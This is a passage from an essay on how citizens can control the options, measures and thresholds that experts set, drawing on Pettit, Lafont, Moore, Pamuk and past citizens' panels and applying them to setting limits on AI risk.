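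Pathway mapping would have done more by showing how much farmland each route needed and how this would affect food prices. Governments would then have had a reason to ask whether they wanted to depend on removal, and what they would give up to avoid it. They might have preferred faster cuts, slower growth or even a less ambitious target. The 2014 report did discuss such side effects, and the example shows that people can map known routes conscientiously while the set of routes reflects assumptions that few readers notice. It doesn't show that mapping fails. One Earth's *New paper proposes next generation Earth system modeling frameworks* describes a later proposal for a new generation of "framing pathways", on the grounds that the choice of pathways strongly influences how people see the climate's future and which responses they choose.

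Modellers did eventually add a route in which people used much less energy while living standards rose. It was one of four pathways the IPCC used in 2018 to illustrate how to limit warming to 1.5°C. This pathway relied on planting trees to remove carbon, but not on burning plants and burying the carbon dioxide. It may prove unrealistic, as critics say the other pathways are. But a citizen who would rather change how people use energy than bet on a future technology could now find that option among the IPCC's pathways, which she could hardly have done in 2014.

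Every list of options reflects someone's judgement, but some lists are better than others. People can check a list by asking whether someone with a common set of values would find an option on it that she could support. If not, they can ask whether anyone has shown that the option she would want wouldn't work.

AI policy could easily contain a bet like the one on carbon removal. A developer may keep training more capable models because it expects better monitoring to arrive in time, much as a climate pathway allows more coal now because someone is supposed to remove the carbon later. The bet may be a good one, but if every policy on a list depends on it, citizens don't get to decide whether to take it, however carefully they compare the policies.

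## How can citizens gain control over options, measures and thresholds?

A citizen who notices that every policy on a list depends on the same uncertain assumption needs a way to act on it, such as lodging an objection that someone has to answer, voting for a representative who will raise the issue, or sitting on a panel that writes a different list. Political philosophers disagree about how much of this power citizens need to count as governing themselves.

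### Citizens as editors

In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit (2004) compares citizens to newspaper editors. Politicians and officials write the laws, and citizens can challenge those laws. Writers who know that an editor may reject or change an article will fix their own work first. The editor shares responsibility even for the articles she leaves alone, because she could have intervened.

Citizens have control over options, measures and thresholds only if they can challenge decisions about them "with some prospect of success". For Pettit, that requires a court, tribunal or ombudsman separate from whoever made the decision. Anyone can criticise a frontier safety framework, but the company that wrote it decides whether the criticism is right, so such frameworks fail his test.

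Pettit wants more expert bodies like electoral commissions, which make decisions at arm's length from politicians but remain under parliament's ultimate control. One of his reasons concerns framing. If a politician asks voters whether they approve of legal prostitution, many will give their moral opinion of prostitution and may never consider whether a regulated system would work better than a ban. A commission could compare the two systems, and citizens could then challenge its work.

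Challenges to a rule work better for correcting what it contains than for adding options its drafters never considered. Pettit relies mainly on elections to bring up missing options, since parties that want votes have a reason to look for popular policies. In the setter model, however, this competition helps little when the rivals all want similar things.

Trade-offs are also hard to challenge. Suppose an agency blocks AI models that add more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a mass attack, and a patients' group argues for a limit of 1 in 1,000. Both sides appeal to reasons everyone recognises, saving lives from attacks and from disease, so a tribunal would have no obvious ground for overruling the agency. Pettit argues that when people disagree about how to weigh shared reasons, those reasons may still support a procedure to settle the matter, such as a vote, an impartial committee or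 a lottery. The patients could then complain that the agency's staff had picked the number when a fairer procedure was available.

### Lafont's test

Cristina Lafont thinks protection from domination isn't enough. In an interview with Marshall in *The Crisis of Democracy*, she says no democracy can require citizens to defer blindly. Citizens defer blindly when they have no democratic control over the people who decide and no reason to expect decisions they would endorse after thinking about their own interests and values. Most deference isn't blind. Voters choose representatives partly for their values and can remove them, and judges apply laws that representatives passed.

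Lafont's test counts against some popular reforms as well as rule by experts. In *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, she imagines a country where short-term panels chosen by lot make the laws. Everyone has the same chance of serving, and nobody stays in power for long. But most people never hear the evidence a panel heard, and they have no particular reason to think its majority decided as they would have. Lafont uses this case against accounts like Pettit's, because nobody in it dominates anyone else, yet the citizens don't control their laws.

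She also has the practical worry that a government can pass a law on the advice of a few well-informed people but still needs everyone else to get vaccinated or change how they travel.

Lafont otherwise keeps Christiano's division of labour, but she wants citizens to watch the means as well, since these can affect fundamental rights. One example is the access rule that would have recorded who asked about which diseases. Since she doesn't expect every voter to study such rules, she wants parties to translate expert knowledge into programmes that voters can compare, although she doubts that today's parties can do this.

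Her preferred route is slow. Her example, the American debate on same-sex marriage, took from 1993 to 2015, while Anthropic changed its framework at least three times in 2026. But a view about how much risk of catastrophe to accept for better medicine can outlast many models, so the public debate doesn't have to keep pace with each release.

### Three routes to judging experts

*Three Models of Democratic Expertise* (Moore, 2020) starts from the premise that lay people can question experts without being able to do their jobs. They can learn enough of the language to ask why an expert chose one measure over another, as a good science journalist does. Moore describes three ways to organise this questioning.

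Citizens can gain control over options, measures and thresholds in three ways. The first is through representatives. Citizens report the problems they experience, or where the shoe pinches, as John Dewey put it, and legislators question the experts. This asks little of voters but a lot of legislators, who need their own research staff so that they don't depend on the government's experts. The second is direct participation, in which ordinary citizens question the experts themselves, for example in a mini-public. The third is through associations, in which people who share an interest find or train their own experts.

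Moore's best example of the third is the AIDS activists who learned enough about clinical trials to challenge what counted as good science. Researchers listened partly because the activists could threaten to stop cooperating with drug trials. Associations can also bring in knowledge that officials overlook. After Chernobyl, British agriculture officials studying fallout's effects on sheep in Cumbria failed to recognise what local farmers knew.

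These routes can conflict. Organisers of mini-publics often exclude activists so that well-organised groups don't dominate, but activists are often the most likely to notice a missing option. Constant challenge can also make a sound scientific consensus look weaker than it is. Experts know this and sometimes hide their disagreements, as economists have done about trade.

The table applies the three accounts to four ways of setting a limit on AI risk. (The verdicts are inferences from what each philosopher says, since none of them discusses these cases.)

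| Who sets the limit | Pettit | Lafont | Moore's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company, which also judges complaints | Fails | Fails | None |
| An agency, with appeals to a tribunal | Passes if appeals can succeed | Passes if elected representatives control the agency | Representatives |
| A random panel, whose decision is final | Fails unless people can challenge it | Fails | Participation |
| A random panel advises and a legislature decides in public | Passes if people can challenge the law | Passes if the wider public can join the debate | Participation and representatives |

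All three accounts require that people outside the expert body can find out what it decided and why, that the experts answer them, and that a good objection can change the result. Pettit and Lafont disagree most about the third row. Pettit could accept a final decision by lot on a disputed question, provided people could challenge the use of the procedure, but Lafont couldn't accept such a decision. Moore thinks a democracy can combine all three routes, but he doesn't claim that they fit together neatly.

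### Four designs that governments have used

Governments have given citizens control over different parts of the framing.

| Design | Who chose the subject? | Who wrote the questions? | What happened to the answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish consensus conferences, from 1987 | A technology board | The citizens | Advice to parliament and the press |
| GM Nation, Britain, 2003 | The government | Organisers, after workshops with the public | The government replied in writing |
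| NICE Citizens Council, Britain, from 2002 | The health body NICE | NICE | NICE adopted some and rejected others |
| East Belgium, from 2019 | A council of citizens | The same council | Parliament has to respond |

The Danish Board of Technology, which parliament had set up to encourage debate about new technology, brought together a panel of about 15 lay people for each conference. They spent two weekends learning about the subject, wrote the questions they wanted answered, and had a say in which experts would answer them. The experts then took questions in public. The panel wrote its report alone, and the experts could correct factual mistakes but not change its conclusions.

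The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and farming. The panel opposed public funding for the genetic engineering of animals, and parliament left such projects out of its new biotechnology programme. After a 1989 conference on food irradiation, parliament decided not to allow it for general use. Some politicians may have already favoured these decisions, so the conferences may only partly explain them.

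Because the citizens wrote the questions, a panel on AI could have asked about jobs even if every expert wanted to talk about weapons. But the Board chose the subject and the timing, and politicians controlled the money. About 25 years after the first conference, politicians ended the Board's public funding, and it had to continue as a private foundation.

The British government divided its review of genetically modified crops into three parts: one on the science, one on the economics, and a public debate called GM Nation, run by an independent board. In early workshops, organisers asked people to describe the issues in their own words. People didn't keep to the government's division and wanted to know who would profit, whether they could trust the companies, and whether ministers had already decided.

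Hundreds of meetings followed in the summer of 2003, and people returned about 37,000 feedback forms. More than half of the respondents did not want the crops ever to be grown in Britain. Most participants had chosen to take part, so the board also recruited 77 people who had not been involved. They were less hostile at first. As they learned more, they became more doubtful about the crops but also saw more potential benefit for medicine and poor countries.

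In March 2004 the government replied that there was no scientific case for a blanket ban and that it would judge each crop separately. It gave conditional approval to one type of maize, which its maker then decided not to sell. Participants had widened the debate to include profit and trust, but ministers went back to the narrower question of safety when they decided. Ministers were entitled to disagree with the public, but they would have been more convincing if they had said which of the public's aims they were rejecting, because a lack of evidence of harm doesn't address objections to a few companies controlling the seed supply.

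**NICE** advises the health service on which treatments are worth their cost. It asked its Citizens Council, made up of 30 members of the public, about values instead of particular drugs, which is close to the role that Christiano gives citizens. One question was whether a year of life should count for more if the patient is young. The council thought not, but said NICE could consider age when it affects how well a treatment works. NICE's guidance on value judgements was similar.

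The council also considered whether to spend extra to save an identifiable person in immediate danger, and most members were in favour. NICE declined to adopt such a rule, explaining that the money would come from other patients who also needed treatment. Because NICE explained this trade-off, patients who disagreed could argue against it, which they could not have done if it had been hidden in a technical specification.

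But NICE wrote the council's questions. By 2008, it was already measuring benefit in years of life adjusted for quality, and it usually approved treatments costing up to £20,000 or £30,000 for each such year. That year it asked the council when to depart from that range. Deciding on exceptions is real influence, but the question did not cover whether the whole range was too low or the measure was wrong. An AI company could likewise ask the public when to make exceptions to its threshold but never how strict the threshold should be.

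The parliament of East Belgium, the country's small German-speaking community, set up a permanent Citizens' Council in 2019. Its 24 members serve for 18 months and choose subjects for separate citizens' assemblies of up to 50 people. The first assemblies dealt with care, inclusive education and housing. Politicians can suggest subjects, as can any group of residents with 100 signatures. Parliament discusses the recommendations with the citizens in public and must give reasons for rejecting any of them. The council then checks what has happened to the recommendations.

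The signatures matter because a small random group can easily miss a minority view. If 5 per cent of people want an option that nobody else has thought of, a random panel of 15 has a 46 per cent chance of including none of them (0.95¹⁵). Even an assembly of 50 has an 8 per cent chance of missing them all. In a community of roughly 80,000 people, only one resident in 800 has to sign to reach 100 signatures.

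Only this one of the four designs lets citizens control the agenda. They can't write laws under it, and an assembly can make useful recommendations only on matters the community has the power to decide. It's hard to tell which policies parliament would have adopted anyway, so the best evidence of success so far is the choice of subjects and the public replies.

### A court for disputed science

None of these designs deals well with experts who settle their disagreements before the public hears about them. In *Politics and Expertise* (2021), the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk proposes that experts on opposing sides argue before a jury of citizens and question each other's evidence and assumptions.

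Pamuk adapted the idea from the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who suggested in 1967 that scientists should act as judges in a court that ruled only on facts. Pamuk gives the decision to citizens because it's hard to separate facts from values when the science is uncertain and people have to act anyway. If the pathologists in the dioxin case had argued before Pamuk's version of the court instead of taking a vote, one side would have had a reason to show the jury the borderline slides and explain the consequences of classifying them each way.

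Disputes about AI tests would suit this format. Opposing experts could argue over whether nine correct steps and one vague one would be enough for a novice, and jurors could ask how a stricter reading would change the verdict.

But someone has to choose the court's two sides. If one expert argues for releasing a model now and the other for releasing it in three months, nobody speaks for the juror who would rather not have the model at all. Giving each side equal time can also make jurors think the profession is evenly split when 95 experts out of 100 agree. The organisers could tell jurors how many experts hold each view and let outsiders apply to present a third case. There is no track record yet to show how well jurors would cope.

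### Who sits on a panel about AI risk?

Experts on AI policy often say that other people should help to set thresholds. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 51 to 78 per cent of experts in one survey agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. *Insights from the AI Action Summit* (Choi and Rogers, 2025) reports that specialists who met in Paris saw thresholds as full of value judgements, which can go unnoticed when thresholds are given as numbers. The specialists wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to be continuously involved.

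The meetings have mostly brought together specialists. The Paris discussion included people from the nuclear and aviation industries, AI companies, non-profits and European government. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed session where 76 experts from 16 countries worked to identify unacceptable risks. Experts from rival institutions can catch one another's mistakes, and people from companies may speak more freely in private. But a panel with equal numbers from government, industry, universities and campaign groups could still have no member who expects to lose a job to AI.

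Opening a consultation to everyone doesn't give citizens control if the questions suit specialists. OECD's *AI Futures* page invited "all interested parties" to its 2024 consultation on thresholds. The questions included which publications they had found useful on the topic and how far thresholds based on computing power were appropriate. Someone who knew nothing about computing power but had firm views on how much danger her family should face would have struggled to express those views.

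Another problem that Ziosi and colleagues list as unsolved is how to turn what stakeholders say into concrete steps for managing risk. They class it as a failure of implementation, which suggests that more agreement in principle won't help much.

One way to make the connection is to ask citizens for the number that evaluators need, which in the laboratory example was the ratio between the harm of a missed danger and the harm of a false alarm. A citizens' panel could hear from patients and biosecurity specialists before choosing it. If the panel judged a missed danger to be 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, evaluators would hold back any model with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous.

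Many people would find it hard to give such a ratio directly. Organisers could ask them to choose between pairs of outcomes, work out the range of ratios that fits their answers, and test whether rewording the questions changes those answers. The panel should also have the right to ask for a second measure if the comparison leaves out something its members care about, such as who gets the medicines or who loses work, which a single ratio doesn't show.

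### How much power to hand over

An organisation also has to decide what will happen to the panel's answer. The Democracy Levels framework, by Ovadya and colleagues, measures how much of this power an organisation has given up, on a scale from 0 to 5. They placed Anthropic's exercise at level 1. They took the idea from the scale for self-driving cars, on which control passes from the driver to the machine in steps.

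The same company can be on different levels for different decisions. It might let the public write rules for its chatbot but keep a veto over model releases. It can also hand over power for a limited time, for example by making a panel's decision binding for two years. That would suit a risk limit, because the company would know when it could ask again and the public would know the limit couldn't be rewritten while the company was racing competitors. By contrast, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes a clause in Google DeepMind's framework saying the company "may engage" outsiders where appropriate. That doesn't commit the company even to level 1.

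Ovadya and colleagues don't think a higher level is always better. If the participants are unrepresentative or badly informed, making their decision binding locks in a bad decision. They therefore suggest also checking whether the organisation can bind itself, whether the public knows about the process and trusts it, and how good the process is, including whether it can withstand manipulation and whether outsiders can follow it.

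The levels don't measure how broad a panel's question is. A panel whose answer fully binds a company might have decided only how politely a chatbot refuses requests, and one with no formal power might have proposed a moratorium. The framework calls the question the remit, and the organisation can keep control of it below level 5. Lafont would object to the upper levels for a different reason, because most citizens would have to accept the decision of a panel they never joined. A legislature could at least partly meet her objection by debating the panel's limit and voting on it.

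### Speed, secrecy and cost

Citizens can't meet for six weekends every time a laboratory finds something alarming, but they can decide in advance how large a chance of disaster should stop a model. Requiring OpenAI to convene a jury before it warned the public about Astra would have delayed the warning. Applying a threshold that citizens had chosen the year before would have taken no longer than applying one that an engineer had chosen.

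New dangers will still appear that no panel has considered. Experts could then set a temporary rule, but someone has to decide what happens when it expires. Delay benefits the experts if the rule stays in force until citizens replace it, and the companies if it lapses. A sensible compromise might be to keep the rule for six months and require the legislature to vote by then on the rule and at least one alternative from a citizens' panel.

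Secrecy is a more serious problem. Evaluators can't publish the steps for making a toxin or the details of an unpatched flaw in a hospital's computers. A panel doesn't need those details to decide how much worse a poisoning is than a delay, but it does need an honest account of what could happen. Citizens also can't check whether evaluators have applied the panel's ratio to a test that only the evaluators have seen, so inspectors with security clearance who don't work for the developer have to check it. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed broadly agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds and that companies should disclose any breach publicly. Without such disclosure, nobody could make the challenges that Pettit wants.

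Cost is a weaker objection. Paying 100 people $200 a day for eight days costs $160,000. Staff, travel and recruitment would add several times that, but a frontier developer could easily afford it. GM Nation held hundreds of meetings on a budget of about £500,000. Citizens' time is scarcer. A panel might manage three or four hard questions in eight days, while a long technical rule can contain dozens of choices. Someone has to pick the few that matter most, which brings back the problem of who sets the agenda.

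### Who frames the framers?

Organisers can steer a panel without cheating, by choosing a friendly subject, inviting speakers who agree with them, or scheduling the awkward question for the last afternoon. Panel designs already in use suggest some protections. Citizens can call their own witnesses, as in Denmark, and opposing groups can check the briefing material before anyone reads it. The organisers can publish every proposal they leave out, with a reason. A developer could also pay into a fund run by an independent body, so that it doesn't choose who organises a panel on its own models.

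Each protection gives someone else some power. An independent body has to appoint its staff, and groups with money will check the briefing material more thoroughly than groups without. Tribunals can also favour groups with money. Lafont warns that large corporations increasingly use courts, even human rights courts, to defend their economic interests against the rights of citizens. If anyone could challenge an AI threshold, developers would probably bring more cases than patients or the unemployed. Public money for challengers would help, though officials would then decide who received it.

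Citizens don't need to keep searching for someone neutral to put at the top, provided that no single group controls every way of adding an option. In East Belgium, the council can choose a subject that parliament would have avoided, and residents can propose one that the council overlooked. Parliament can reject the resulting advice, but it has to do so in public, and voters can remove its members. An AI developer that funded a citizens' panel, picked its subject, supplied its experts and judged the complaints would control every way of adding an option, even if it chose the panel's members by a fair lottery.
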